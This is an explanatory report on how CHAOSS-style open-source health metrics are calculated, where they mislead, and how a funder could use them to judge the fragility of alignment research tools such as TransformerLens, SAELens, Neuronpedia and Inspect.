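# Health metrics for open-source projects applied to alignment research infrastructure

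## What are project health metrics, and which alignment tools could they be applied to?

Project health metrics are numbers, computed from an open-source project's public record, that indicate whether people are still maintaining the software and how well they are coping. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy, change and share. Its users seldom have a contract with its developers, so if the developers stop work, nobody is obliged to fix it. Companies, governments and foundations that rely on open-source software use the metrics to get some warning of trouble.

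Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, depends on open-source tools. Some let researchers inspect the numbers inside a language model while it runs, and others test models and record the results. Together, these tools make up alignment research infrastructure. Anyone who funds the research has an interest in knowing which tools are close to failing, and the public record provides free evidence about all of them in much the same form.

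### How an open-source project works

A project keeps its files in a repository, which also stores every past change. Most repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site owned by Microsoft; GitLab is a competitor. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes its author's name and the date, so outsiders can see years later who did what.

A repair to TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, shows how the other parts fit together. Models from the openly available Bloom family produced strange output in the library when a user turned on caching, a common way to speed up a model by avoiding recomputing earlier words. A user who notices a problem like this can file an issue, which is a public report of a bug, a question or a request. In this case a contributor wrote a correction and submitted it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer,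 who has the right and the duty to accept changes and publish releases, then has to judge the proposal. A release is a numbered version that users install, and the Bloom correction reached them in version 2.9.0, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*.

The next version, 2.9.1, contained almost nothing new and was released only to deal with a change in a dependency, a separate piece of software that the library needs to run. Even a finished tool needs upkeep because the software it depends on keeps changing. A project that needs TransformerLens is in turn its downstream dependent and inherits its faults.

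Nearly every step in this sequence leaves a dated public entry, and the metrics are calculated from those entries. A repository does not show other things that can determine whether a project survives, such as a maintainer's plan to change jobs or the date a grant runs out. It also shows only some of the conversation about a project. The TransformerLens maintainers ask users to raise concrete problems as GitHub issues but to discuss large contributions and important new uses on Slack, where a program that reads GitHub data will not find them.

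### CHAOSS and its metrics

The most widely shared definitions of project health metrics come from CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software), a project of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts the Linux kernel and hundreds of other open-source projects. Zemlin (2017) announced CHAOSS on the Foundation's behalf on 11 September 2017, in *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Improve It*. He wrote that open-source code makes up over 80 percent of any technology product, and asked how a company could tell which projects to rely on, including whether a project would grow or shrink and whether it depended on one organisation or many.

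Until then, researchers and companies had each measured projects in their own way. CHAOSS set out to agree on "implementation-agnostic" metrics, whose definitions fix what to count but not which program counts it, and to build free software to do the counting. Sixteen organisations joined at the start, including Mozilla, Red Hat, the Eclipse Foundation and several universities. Three academics in the founding group, Tom Mens, Bram Adams and Josianne Marsan, asked whether anyone could measure the health of a software ecosystem accurately enough to predict disruptive events and avoid them. That was a research question in 2017, and CHAOSS's founding aims did not include prediction.

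CHAOSS separates metrics from metrics models. A metric answers one question about a community, as CHAOSS's *Metrics and Metrics Models* explains, while a metrics model is a set of metrics meant to be read together for one purpose. A working group has built such models since August 2021, on the grounds that a single metric is seldom useful alone and that nobody uses the whole collection at once. The model most relevant to a small research tool is the Starter Project Health model, which has four parts:

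- The contributor absence factor is the smallest number of people who together make half of the contributions. Its older name is the bus factor, from the grim question of how many people a bus would have to hit before the project stalled.
- Time to first response runs from the opening of an issue or pull request to the first human reply.
- The change request closure ratio compares the pull requests closed in a period with those open in the same period. "Change request" is CHAOSS's term for a pull request.
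- Release frequency is the number of published versions in a period.

Dawn Foster, who designed the model and was CHAOSS's director of data science, presents it as a corrective to judging projects by popularity. In *Measuring Open Source project health*, she argues that a project's stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark it, reveal little about its condition. She uses the model's numbers to decide what to do. Someone who makes a tenth of the commits may be ready to become a maintainer, and someone who makes five or six percent may be worth mentoring. For the two measures of responsiveness, she cares more about the trend than the level.

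Foster wrote this advice for people inside a project, who know enough to correct a misleading figure. She warns that dashboards contain errors, that documentation and community work may not show up in a repository, and that readers should apply "a reality filter" based on their knowledge of the project. An outside funder has less of that knowledge. CHAOSS does have funders in mind, since Foster and Germonprez, in *CHAOSS*, list working groups on funding impact and on scientific software among its efforts. But the starter model is meant for self-improvement, so a funder who uses it to inspect a project has to ask the maintainers for the missing context.

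### The programs that compute the metrics

Five programs matter here, and they differ most in what they can see.

GrimoireLab came from Bitergia, a Spanish software analytics company, and was among the founding contributions to CHAOSS. It collects data from more than 30 kinds of sources, including mailing lists and chat, merges the different identities one person may use, and records each contributor's employer. One of its analyses sorts contributors into core, regular and casual. Its ready-made charts suit community managers who want to watch trends.

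Augur, which the CHAOSS co-founder Sean Goggins long led, loads the history of many repositories into a relational database that analysts can query however they like. Most users see the results through a dashboard called 8Knot. Augur left CHAOSS in the spring of 2026. CHAOSS now offers *CollectOSS*, a very similar program that reads GitHub and GitLab, and reports that it collects data on over 40,000 repositories in production. CollectOSS looks like a continuation of Augur's code. Its record on ecosyste.ms gives a creation date of 21 April 2026, yet the repository holds 12,856 commits, slightly more than Augur's 12,740. A metric that relied on the creation date would treat ten years of work as a new project.

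ecosyste.ms is itself the fourth program: a public index of software packages and repositories, run as a non-profit initiative under Open Source Collective, an organisation that holds money on behalf of open-source projects. ecosyste.ms' *About* counts 12.1 million packages, 24.5 billion dependency links and 1.9 million maintainers, and names the French government and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative among the organisations whose work it has informed, funding strategies included. Its coverage is broad but uneven. Another of its pages lists 357 million repositories and commit data for 8.76 million, or about one in forty, so a tool may appear in the index without the contributor history that an absence factor requires. Its strength for a funder is the dependency data, which can show what else would break if a tool failed. Its developers also work with CHAOSS: Nesbitt (2025), in *Open source activity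 in 2025*, reports that he co-founded a CHAOSS working group on package metadata.

LFX Insights, which the Linux Foundation relaunched in May 2025, comes closest to an overall verdict, giving each project a health score from 0 to 100 and a label. For example, Linux Foundation's *Kubernetes* gives the widely used system for running software across many servers a score of 71 and the label "Healthy", and lists 406 active maintainers and a median response time of 13 days. In October 2025, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation's branch for cloud software, listed four components of the score, including popularity (*LFX Insights*, 2025). Linux Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes three: maintainer health, security and supply chain, and development activity. Because the components have changed, scores from different dates may measure different things.

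Coverage is the larger obstacle for alignment tools. LFX Insights includes projects that the Linux Foundation hosts and others that rank high on a "criticality score", which measures how essential a project is to the wider software world. Research libraries with a few thousand specialist users are unlikely to rank high on it. Users can propose additions, but a funder who wants the same figures for every alignment tool will probably have to compute them with CollectOSS or GrimoireLab, or take raw data from ecosyste.ms.

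### Six alignment tools

Alignment research infrastructure consists mainly of interpretability libraries, which help researchers work out how a model arrives at its answers, and evaluation frameworks, which help them measure what a model can do and how it behaves in tests.

Funding for some of these tools is public because it passed through Manifund, a website where donors give selected individuals, called regrantors, a budget to distribute. One regrantor is Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists his donations, three of which went to tools in the table below. The larger sum for Neuronpedia comes from a funding application in which Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom report money that projects associated with Joseph Bloom received over twelve months.

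| Tool | What it does | Who maintains it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Loads open language models, records their internal activations and lets a researcher alter them during a run | Jonah Larson, primary maintainer since February 2026, with Bryce Meyer | $13,000 in bridge funding through Manifund; the project's page names no standing funder |
| SAELens | Trains and studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activity into more readable features | Decode Research, with David Chanin | $6,800 through Manifund, shared with other Decode projects |
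| Neuronpedia | Website, with open code since March 2025, for browsing and steering model features and tracing circuits | Decode Research; Johnny Lin is co-founder and engineer | Grants to Decode Research; projects associated with Bloom received over $500,000 through Decode and Neuronpedia in a year |
| nnsight | Reads and edits a model's internals, on the user's machine or on remote computers | The team of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation, through NDIF |
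| Inspect | Framework for writing and running evaluations of models | UK AI Security Institute | UK government |
| Inspect Evals | Collection of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute as founding partners | $19,703 through Manifund, besides the partners' own contributions |

For nnsight, Inspect and Inspect Evals, the table lists the organizations that built the tools. This is less informative than a current list of who reviews pull requests, and a funder would want to confirm who maintains them now. Even a project's own page can be unreliable about its maintainers. The top of the TransformerLens page lists Meyer and Larson as maintainers, but the credits further down list only Meyer.

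The tools share funders more than they share maintainers. Nanda's three donations totalled $39,503, about a fifth of what he gave in a single donation to Forethought, a research organisation. The sums are small, but they make him a donor to three of the six tools, one of which he created. If his priorities changed, all three would be affected at once. Metrics that cover one repository at a time cannot show this shared weakness.

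Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the AI company Anthropic, because he found little public software for studying a model's internals and wanted people outside large companies to be able to do the work. These people are also hurt most when such a tool fails. A company's interpretability team can use internal software instead, but independent researchers and students on the ARENA course, which uses TransformerLens in its interpretability exercises, usually have no substitute.

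### Fragile tools and four kinds of failure

A tool is fragile if people other than its author use it and its upkeep would stop if one person or one source of money were lost. A library that one student wrote and nobody else runs is not fragile in this sense, because losing it would harm no one. Neuronpedia has many users, so whether it is fragile depends on who could take over from Lin and how many funders Decode Research has.

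A project's health depends on its contributors' skills as well as their number. Decode Research lost the member with the main research background, and Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* records the concern that the group still had a very strong engineer but needed someone who understood the research. The grant helped to bring in David Chanin to fill that gap. An absence factor would have shown one fewer contributor but not the loss of research knowledge.

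Fragility may matter less than it used to for a small viewer or a plotting script, because AI systems have made software cheap to write. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) observe in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that an interpretability tool now often costs a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. This argument is weaker for a library whose value lies in correct results that different groups can compare, because whoever rebuilds it has to check the new version against the models again. The harm from losing a tool also depends on how it fails, and four kinds of failure need separate treatment.

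**Maintenance stops.** Abandonment is the lasting end of maintenance, which researchers usually infer from a set period without commits. Augur recently came close to this. On 29 March 2026 Goggins moved the program out of CHAOSS's GitHub organisation and resigned from the board. CHAOSS (2026) states that he did not consult the other Augur maintainers and that he feared for his ownership of the project and his ability to apply for research grants. In *Built by CHAOSS Co-Founders to Improve Augur from the Ground Up*, the developers of Augur's successor, Aveloxis, dispute the blame and object to governance changes that removed protections for software authors without consulting the Augur team. By 15 April AugurLabs was advising users to switch to Aveloxis.

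Little in Augur's activity would have predicted the split. The same developers describe it as first among CHAOSS's repositories for issues opened and closed, and as the most used of them through April 2026. They have an interest in that claim, but if it is roughly right, a dashboard would have shown a busy project up to the week of the split. The cause was a dispute over control. During the same weeks, CHAOSS also lost its director of data science when the three-year Alfred P. Sloan Foundation grant that paid for the post ended on schedule, as Fast Wonder Blog's *Transitions* (2026) announced. The grant's end date was known from the start, but commit histories don't record that kind of information.

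Dormancy is a period without activity that may or may not end, so it can be mistaken for abandonment. For example, Neuronpedia's blog had no posts between 6 August and 12 November 2025, but the next post included an apology for the delay and covered a long list of new work. Anyone who tracked only the blog could have wrongly concluded that work had stopped.

**The tool stops supporting the models people study.** A library can fall behind its field even with a diligent maintainer. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside one common implementation. Researchers could write analysis code once and run it on any supported model, but each new architecture took substantial work to add. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged and the number of open issues requesting particular models kept growing. The new version wraps the original model code from Hugging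 Face, the main public library of open models, and needs only a small adapter for each architecture. It launched with support for 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0.

This failure was publicly visible in those unanswered requests, but the starter metrics would have detected it poorly, because a maintainer who replies within an hour that a model will have to wait scores very well on time to first response. To notice it, a funder would have to read the issues or compare the list of supported models with the models that appear in new papers.

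**Results become wrong without notice.** The Bloom repair fixed an error of this kind. The program ran, so a researcher who did not compare its output with the original model's had no reason to suspect a problem. Version 2.9.0 corrected several similar faults, and according to its release notes, a number of models now behave more like the originals. Larson calls any divergence between the library's rebuilt models and the originals "a latent source of bugs".

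A documented change can have a similar effect on a careless user. The older loading method adjusted a model's weights, for example by folding a normalisation step into neighbouring steps. These adjustments preserve the model's predictions but alter intermediate numbers that interpretability researchers measure. The new method leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old treatment, so someone comparing measurements from the two loaders may mistake a difference caused by the loading method for a finding.

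Activity metrics reveal almost nothing about silent errors, and can even mislead, because a burst of corrections can be mistaken for healthy development. A project's tests are better evidence. TransformerLens 3.0 includes a suite that compares each adapter's output with that of the Hugging Face model and publishes which models have passed. The suite does not yet cover the Mamba family, whose design differs from the usual transformer, though 81 separate tests do. A funder can look up all of this before a mistake surfaces, but the four starter metrics include none of it.

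**An attacker takes over the release channel.** Users install new versions on trust, so whoever can publish a release can run code on their machines. The best-known attempt involved XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include. A contributor under the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work for its tired sole maintainer, gained the power to publish releases, and put a backdoor in two versions. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating unusually slow logins.

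On paper, XZ was recovering while the attack advanced, because it had gained a second active maintainer, which is what a low contributor absence factor is supposed to prompt. CNCF nonetheless cites the XZ attempt in support of LFX Insights as "an early warning system", alongside Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library, and the removal of left-pad, a tiny package whose author withdrew it in 2016 and broke thousands of other projects. The three failures have little in common. The XZ record did show an overworked sole maintainer before the attack, and help at that point might have denied the attacker an opening. But each additional contributor who makes a project less dependent on one person also adds an account through which hostile code could enter, and the metric doesn't show who controls that account.

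Funders need to know which of these failures show up in public data early enough to act on. Larson's experience gives a rough idea of how early that is. He began following the TransformerLens work in the summer of 2025, contributed from the autumn and took over in February 2026, with his predecessor still available to help. Preparing one successor therefore took about half a year in favourable conditions, not counting the time needed to arrange a grant. By that standard, months without commits come too late as a warning, so useful signals would have to appear while the project still looks active.

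## How are contributor concentration, response time and release cadence calculated?

To spot trouble while a tool still looks active, a funder can use a spreadsheet to calculate the four starter metrics and the elephant factor, which shows how work is divided among employers. But CHAOSS leaves several decisions to whoever runs the calculation, and those decisions can make a fragile project look safe.

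The starter model grew out of work at VMware, a software company with repositories in a few dozen separate GitHub organisations. According to CHAOSS's *Starter Project Health Metrics Model*, VMware's open-source office wanted measures that any employee could use without training, and it did not rank projects against each other. According to its *Metrics FAQ*, CHAOSS keeps editing its definitions and takes an official snapshot every April and October. Anyone who publishes a figure should therefore note which version it follows.

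### Contributor absence factor

CHAOSS's *Contributor Absence Factor* defines the factor as the smallest number of people who together made at least half of all contributions over a period. If the contribution counts per person, sorted from largest to smallest, are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ and their total is T, the factor is the smallest k for which c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≥ T/2.

CHAOSS gives an example with eight contributors, who made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions. Half of the total is 1,237.5, and the top two people made 1,433, so the factor is 2. A low factor means the project would lose much of its working capacity if very few people left. One VMware project had a factor of 5, and the office judged that it would continue with little interruption if a couple of people suddenly left.

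Under CHAOSS's formula, a project with a contributor absence factor of 2 loses half of its usual work once the two people it counts leave. The *Contributor Absence Factor* page on openCode, a platform where German public bodies share code, instead describes the factor as the number of people who can leave without putting the project at risk of becoming orphaned, so the number is easy to misread by one.

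Ties can also distort the factor for small teams. If two people make 50 commits each, one of them alone reaches half, so the factor is 1, the same as for a sole maintainer. LFX Insights has used a threshold of "51%+", which would give 2. A lack of data can produce contradictory results. The LFX Insights page for the *Joint Development Foundation* showed 0 active contributors in the last quarter beside a warning that the project depended on a single contributor.

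A more serious weakness is that one number cannot describe how the work is spread among contributors. Take two hypothetical projects with 100 commits each. In project A, one person made 45 commits, three others made 6, 5 and 5, and 39 people made one each. In project B, four people made 26, 25, 25 and 24. The top two people made 51 commits in both projects, so both have a factor of 2.

| | Project A | Project B |
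|---|---|---|
| Commits by the most active person | 45 | 26 |
| Commits by the next person | 6 | 25 |
| Factor at 50 percent | 2 | 2 |
| Factor at 80 percent | 23 | 4 |
| Factor at 50 percent, without people who made one commit | 1 | 2 |

The difference is clearest in the row for the next person. If the most active person leaves project B, someone who did nearly as much is still there. In project A, the most active remaining person would have made six commits and may not know most of the code.

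Raising the threshold to 80 percent helps only if the reader compares the number of people needed at both thresholds. Project A's number rises from 2 to 23, which indicates a small core and many occasional helpers. Project B's rises from 2 to 4, which indicates a small team that shares the work evenly. Anyone who assumed that a higher number was safer would rank the two projects the wrong way round. Reading the top two contributors' shares is usually quicker.

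Project A's occasional helpers also affect its factor at 50 percent. Without the 39 people who made a single commit, the lead developer made 45 of the remaining 61 commits, or 74 percent, and the factor falls to 1. CHAOSS similarly warns in its *Practitioner Guide* on contributor sustainability that many drive-by contributors can mask a lack of dedicated maintainers. A pass mark does not solve this, since project A would pass under openCode's sample configuration, which requires a factor of at least 2 over six months.

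### Choices that change the absence factor

**The time window** has the largest effect on an old project. Suppose twelve people each made 100 commits to a library over several years, and in the past year one of them made another 40 while the rest made none. The factor is 6 over the library's whole life but 1 over the past year. The reverse can happen when a founder who left years ago made most of a project's commits and several newcomers now share the work.

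Bitergia's *The Pony Factor* (2022) recommends calculating the factor over a window of about a year and moving the window forward to see how the factor changes. It also describes an augmented pony factor, which leaves out inactive people. CNCF's *Project Health Measurement* suggests one window per release, or one per quarter for projects that release irregularly. A quarter is short for a research library, because if it contains only eight commits, one contributor's holiday can change the factor.

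**The unit of contribution** determines who appears to matter. Suppose a maintainer makes 40 commits directly and a contributor sends five pull requests of ten commits each. If the project keeps every commit, the contributor leads by 50 to 40. If maintainers squash each pull request into a single commit, as GitHub allows, the maintainer leads by 40 to 5. The factor is 1 in both cases, but the one person it counts is different. Counting pull requests would leave the maintainer out. CHAOSS permits any of these units, as well as issues, comments and documentation, so a figure means little unless its author names the unit.

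LFX Insights still uses the old name, "bus factor", but calculates it differently. Its page for *Connect RPC*, a tool that lets programs call one another over a network, gives a bus factor of 16 because 16 active maintainers have merge rights, meaning permission to accept changes into the code. This helps a funder who wants to know who could keep a project open after someone leaves. But a project with four such maintainers, one of whom does all the work, would score 4 on this measure and 1 on CHAOSS's.

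**Split identities** make a project look safer than it is. A developer may commit from a university address at work and a personal address at home. If project A's lead did this and the program counted the two addresses as different people, with 23 and 22 commits, the project's bus factor would rise from 2 to 3. Merging each person's accounts, as GrimoireLab does, prevents this. In a GitHub discussion among CHAOSS members about renaming the bus factor, one commenter asked whether it would be so bad if projects gamed the metric, since they would have to attract more people. That holds if more people share the work, but a second email address can raise the number without anyone joining the project.

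**Bots**, such as programs that automatically open pull requests to update a project's dependencies, distort the factor in the other direction. If one added 110 commits to project B's 100, it would account for more than half of the total, and the project's factor would fall to 1, with the bot counted as the key person. An analyst can filter out accounts labelled as bots, but *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* (2026) points out that coding agents often post from ordinary accounts.

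**The choice of repositories** matters when one group runs several. If the same engineer at Decode Research were doing most of the work on both SAELens and Neuronpedia, calculating a separate factor for each repository would not reveal it. Combining repositories also has a drawback, because CNCF warns that areas of a project that are doing well can mask others in difficulty.

Some work never reaches the repository. A person who answers most questions about a library on Slack, or who teaches new researchers to use it, may have no commits. Code review is a partial exception, since GitHub stores the reviewer's comments, but a program that reads only the commit history credits the author of the change. CHAOSS observes that maintainers commonly underestimate how much time such tasks take. Leaving this work out can hide an essential person, or several helpers who would step in if someone left.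 For a small alignment tool, one person's unseen work could be most of the support users get, so a funder should ask the maintainers who does what before trusting the factor.

### Elephant factor

The elephant factor is the same calculation for employers, the smallest number of organisations whose staff together made half of the commits. Bitergia coined the term in 2015, as it recounts in *Metric of the Month*, basing it on the pony factor, which Daniel Gruno devised for the Apache Software Foundation to count the fewest people behind half of a codebase. The elephant factor is 4 if eight companies each make 12.5 percent of the commits, and 1 if a single company makes half of them.

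The overview in CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* contains a mistake that could mislead a funder. It associates a high factor with heavy reliance on a few companies, but the formula on the same page gives the opposite result, because it takes more companies to account for half of the contributions when no company dominates. Bitergia correctly explains that a project with a high elephant factor can better withstand one company's change of strategy, and that a factor of 1 indicates the greatest possible dependence.

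Finding out who employs each contributor is much harder than calculating the metrics. Most tools, including GrimoireLab and Augur, guess from email domains, and CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* on organisational participation warns that the result is almost never accurate enough to use without manual cleaning. Many people commit from personal addresses or hide their address. They also change jobs, so the data must include when they worked for each organisation. CNCF pays a full-time contractor to keep this data current for its projects, but CHAOSS still calls it imperfect.

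Project B's elephant factor depends on how a program handles missing employer data. If the person with 26 commits uses a university address and the other three use Gmail, a program that drops unknown employers gives an elephant factor of 1, while one that treats each Gmail user as a separate organisation gives 2. If all four are in the same laboratory, the true answer is 1. Contributors to a research tool may be students with personal accounts, so the team's web page is likely to be more reliable than the software.

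Having one employer behind a project is not always bad. CHAOSS cites a 2019 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that people who contribute mostly during working hours are less likely to leave, although those who do leave more often do so because of a new job. However, a company can withdraw many maintainers at once. Commit data will not show when that might happen, because it depends on the employer's plans and on how long the money lasts, which funding measures cover.

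### Time to first response

CHAOSS's *Time to First Response* measures the time from when an issue, pull request or email is posted to when it gets its first reply. The calculation should exclude automated replies. For issues, CHAOSS also excludes replies by the person who opened the issue, since people often add details to their own reports.

Response time helps show whether people who approach a project get attention. Newcomers who hear nothing may not try again, which leaves the project with fewer potential maintainers. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* on responsiveness cites a 2017 GitHub survey in which 95 percent of contributors said that responsive maintainers were very or somewhat important in deciding whether to contribute.

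A project receives many issues, so the analyst has to summarise the response times. Suppose maintainers answer eight of ten issues after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 20 days, and never answer the other two. The mean for the eight answered issues is 5.9 days, but the 20-day wait makes up more than two-fifths of their total waiting time. The median, or middle value, is less sensitive to one long delay. Here it is 3.5 days, halfway between the two middle values of 3 and 4.

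That figure excludes the two people whose issues have had no reply. If their waits are counted as longer than any completed wait, the fifth and sixth of the ten waits are 4 and 6 days, so the median is 5 days. This works as long as both issues have been open for more than six days. An issue opened yesterday may still get a prompt reply, so an analyst should either leave it out or wait. The mean can't be calculated this way, because an unanswered issue has no response time to average.

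Programs that count only answered issues can therefore make a project that ignores some issues look more responsive than it is. The public dashboard of MUI, a company that makes interface components for websites, showed that three-quarters of first replies to new issues came within 203 hours, or about eight and a half days. That figure was based on nine answered issues from the previous 30 days. The same dashboard counted 117 new issues over 90 days, or about 39 a month, so the figure probably covered a minority of them. Some of the others may not have needed a reply, but readers can't tell from the response time alone.

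VMware avoided the problem by setting a benchmark that every pull request should get a human response within two business days. Its chart had one line for all pull requests and another for those that met the benchmark, and the gap showed how far the team had fallen behind. Under a similar rule of two calendar days, three of the ten issues in the example (30 percent) were answered on time. Unanswered issues stay in the total, so nobody has to assign them a response time. Counting business days also matters, because a question asked on Friday evening and answered on Monday morning has waited more than two calendar days but hardly any working time.

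Analysts also have to choose whose replies count. Under the basic definition, a comment from another user with the same problem is a human response, even if nobody who can fix the fault has seen the report. CHAOSS offers a filter that counts only maintainers' replies, and a funder who wants to know whether maintainers are coping should use it. Bots need the same care here as in commit counts, because an automatic thank-you on every report brings the median response time down to seconds, however slowly maintainers reply.

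With so few issues, the median is hard to interpret. If maintainers had answered the two neglected issues after one day each, the median of the ten would have been 2.5 days instead of 5. A specialist tool may receive only about ten issues in a quarter, so a change of that size doesn't necessarily mean the project has changed.

### Change request closure ratio

CHAOSS's *Change Request Closure Ratio* is the number of closed pull requests in a period divided by the number of open ones. A high ratio means that maintainers are keeping up with proposals, while a low one suggests that there are too few maintainers or that they have too much to do. The CHAOSS page for the starter model instead compares open requests with closed ones, so a high value there would be a bad sign. Anyone reading the ratio from a dashboard needs to check which number is the numerator.

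The word "open" is also ambiguous. Suppose that a project begins a quarter with 30 pull requests waiting, receives 20 more and closes 18. Four calculations are then possible:

- Closed requests divided by those opened during the quarter: 18/20, or 0.90.
- Closed requests divided by those still open at the end: 18/32, or 0.56.
- Closed requests divided by all that were open at any time in the quarter: 18/50, or 0.36.
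- All that were open at any time divided by those closed: 50/18, or 2.8.

The 0.90 figure shows whether the maintainers are keeping pace, and any value below 1 means that the backlog is growing. The 0.36 figure also reflects old requests that a previous maintainer may have neglected. Both are useful, but if a funder compared one tool's 0.90 with another's 0.36, the difference could come from how the ratios are defined rather than from how well the tools are maintained.

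"Closed" covers both the pull requests that maintainers accepted and those they rejected. CHAOSS offers a filter to separate the two, which helps when a project clears out old requests. If the maintainers in the example had also rejected 25 old requests in one afternoon, they would have closed 43 against 20 new ones, a ratio of 2.15, though the rejections would have added no code. CHAOSS encourages maintainers to close requests they will never merge, because a clear refusal is kinder than an indefinite wait. An unusually high ratio in one quarter is therefore worth checking before treating it as a recovery.

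### Release frequency

CHAOSS counts small point releases along with major versions because urgent security fixes usually come out in small releases. According to CHAOSS's *Release Frequency*, the metric matters because users have no easy way to get an unreleased fix and may go on running software with a known vulnerability.

The number of releases per year doesn't show how they are spaced. A project that releases every two months has six releases a year, and so does one that publishes six versions in two weeks after a faulty launch, then nothing for the rest of the year. The longest gap between releases distinguishes the two. On VMware's chart, one project had gone about three months without a release, which the open-source office thought could matter if there had been any security concerns in that time. CHAOSS suggests that a steady release rhythm can be a sign of a stable or mature project.

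The count also gives every release the same weight, so TransformerLens 2.9.1, which only dealt with a changed dependency, adds as much as the overhaul in version 3.0. CHAOSS lets analysts separate releases by type, such as major versions, minor versions, bug fixes and previews.

The calculated release cadence also depends on where the program looks for releases. Projects may publish on GitHub, on a website, or on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. A program that checks only GitHub reports zero releases for a tool that publishes only on PyPI. The metric doesn't apply to a website such as Neuronpedia, which can change every day without a numbered version.

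The right release rate varies by project. A library that has to keep up with new language models probably needs more releases than a finished plotting tool. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* on security gives a more direct test, which is to list the past year's security patches and check whether a release followed each one. Frequent releases don't guarantee a pass, and a project with two releases a year can pass if both came out promptly after a fix.

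### What CHAOSS advises when a number looks bad

For years, CHAOSS published definitions and tools but avoided telling people what to do with the results, because no single approach suits every project. *From Data to Action* (Foster, 2025) explains that CHAOSS began writing practitioner guides after learning that many people lacked the experience to interpret the numbers. CHAOSS now lists eleven guides, including one on the impact of research software.

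The guides on these metrics share a procedure, which is to look at the trend, talk to people who work on the project, collect more data if the cause is still unclear, choose no more than two or three improvements, and keep measuring. CHAOSS recommends talking to people before choosing a remedy because a bad number often has an innocent explanation. For example, when one person makes more than 60 percent of a project's commits, the risk is fairly low if the project is mostly documentation that many people could update, but high if the code is complex and widely used, which better describes most interpretability libraries.

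If the risk is real, CHAOSS advises recruiting before the key person leaves, to allow time to train a successor. A maintainer can start by giving a regular contributor responsibility for one part of the code, or by asking a specific person to review a specific change, since a general request for help is easy to ignore. A sole maintainer should also write a succession plan. At a minimum, somebody else needs instructions for updating the software and publishing a release, and administrative access to everything required. A funder could ask for that before paying for anything else, because it costs little and protects users if the maintainer disappears without warning.

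CHAOSS warns against asking maintainers to work faster when replies are slow or the closure ratio is low, because pressure may bring a short-term improvement and then burn people out. It recommends adding reviewers to reduce maintainers' work on each proposal, telling contributors how long a reply normally takes, and asking them to keep changes small, perhaps no more than 500 to 800 lines. Someone who takes over community questions or documentation can also free a maintainer's time for code.

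When one organisation does most of the work on a project, it should first decide whether it wants outside contributors and, if it does, move its planning and discussions into public channels. An outside organisation that relies on the tool can lend staff time. CHAOSS suggests asking the project to document how it makes decisions and accepts contributions, since a team that refuses probably won't welcome outsiders.

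CHAOSS favours trends because single values are noisy and there is no universal threshold for good health. Its introductory *Practitioner Guide* suggests adding up the data by month and looking for improvement or decline over three to six months. A drop in July or December may only mean that people are on holiday, and a conference or a major release can have a similar effect. Comparing a project with its own past also avoids comparing a small library with something the size of Kubernetes. CHAOSS advises avoiding comparisons between projects where possible, and otherwise comparing only similar ones. A funder who has to choose between tools can't avoid comparisons, but could compare interpretability libraries with one another and leave websites out.

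Trends can also mislead. *When Metrics Go Wrong*, by the open-source software company Red Hat, describes a rise in bug reports that came from an influx of new users, and notes that a spike in mailing-list messages may be a quarrel between two or three people. Trends also take time to appear. If a funder waits for six months of decline before paying for a new maintainer, that person may need another six months to settle in, as Larson did at TransformerLens. By then, a year will have passed since the trouble began.

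The advice to look at trends suits response times and closure ratios better than it suits contributor concentration. Responsiveness varies with the season and the workload, so a single bad month is weak evidence. But a tool that has depended on one person since its first release has been at risk from the start, even though the trend in its absence factor is flat.

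## How can a funder measure where a project's money comes from and how long it will last?

A maintainer whose grant ends in three weeks writes code, answers issues and publishes releases much as before, so the starter metrics don't change before the money runs out and may not change afterwards. One contributor to Inspect received two grants of $10,000 through Manifund for full-time work on the software. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, he reports working unpaid for five months while he looked for longer-term support. Commit counts would have included this work but not shown that it was unpaid.

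*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) notes that repositories do not publish detailed information about funding sources or amounts. Some funders could not supply it either. The European Commission's Next Generation Internet initiative provided €140 million for more than 1,200 projects between 2019 and 2024, mostly through intermediaries, and keeps no central register of what each project received and when.

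### What CHAOSS measures about funding

CHAOSS's *Funding* is a metrics model for judging whether a project has enough financial support to last. Its metrics concern paid work rather than money in hand. They cover whether contributors are volunteers or sponsored, what kinds of work sponsors pay for, how many organisations take part, how much influence they have, and what their staff time costs.

A funder needs contributors' cooperation to tell which of them are volunteers and which are sponsored, because the method in CHAOSS's *Contribution Attribution* relies mainly on what they choose to disclose. CHAOSS's *Labor Investment* calculates the cost of staff time by multiplying the number of contributions of each type by the average hours each one takes and by the hourly pay, then adding up the results. If employees submit 30 pull requests in a month at four hours each and deal with 40 issues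 at one hour each, and they earn $50 an hour, their employer has invested $8,000. The funder can count the pull requests and issues in the repository, but has to get the hours and pay from the employer. The result measures only past spending, so it doesn't show how long the employer will keep supporting the project.

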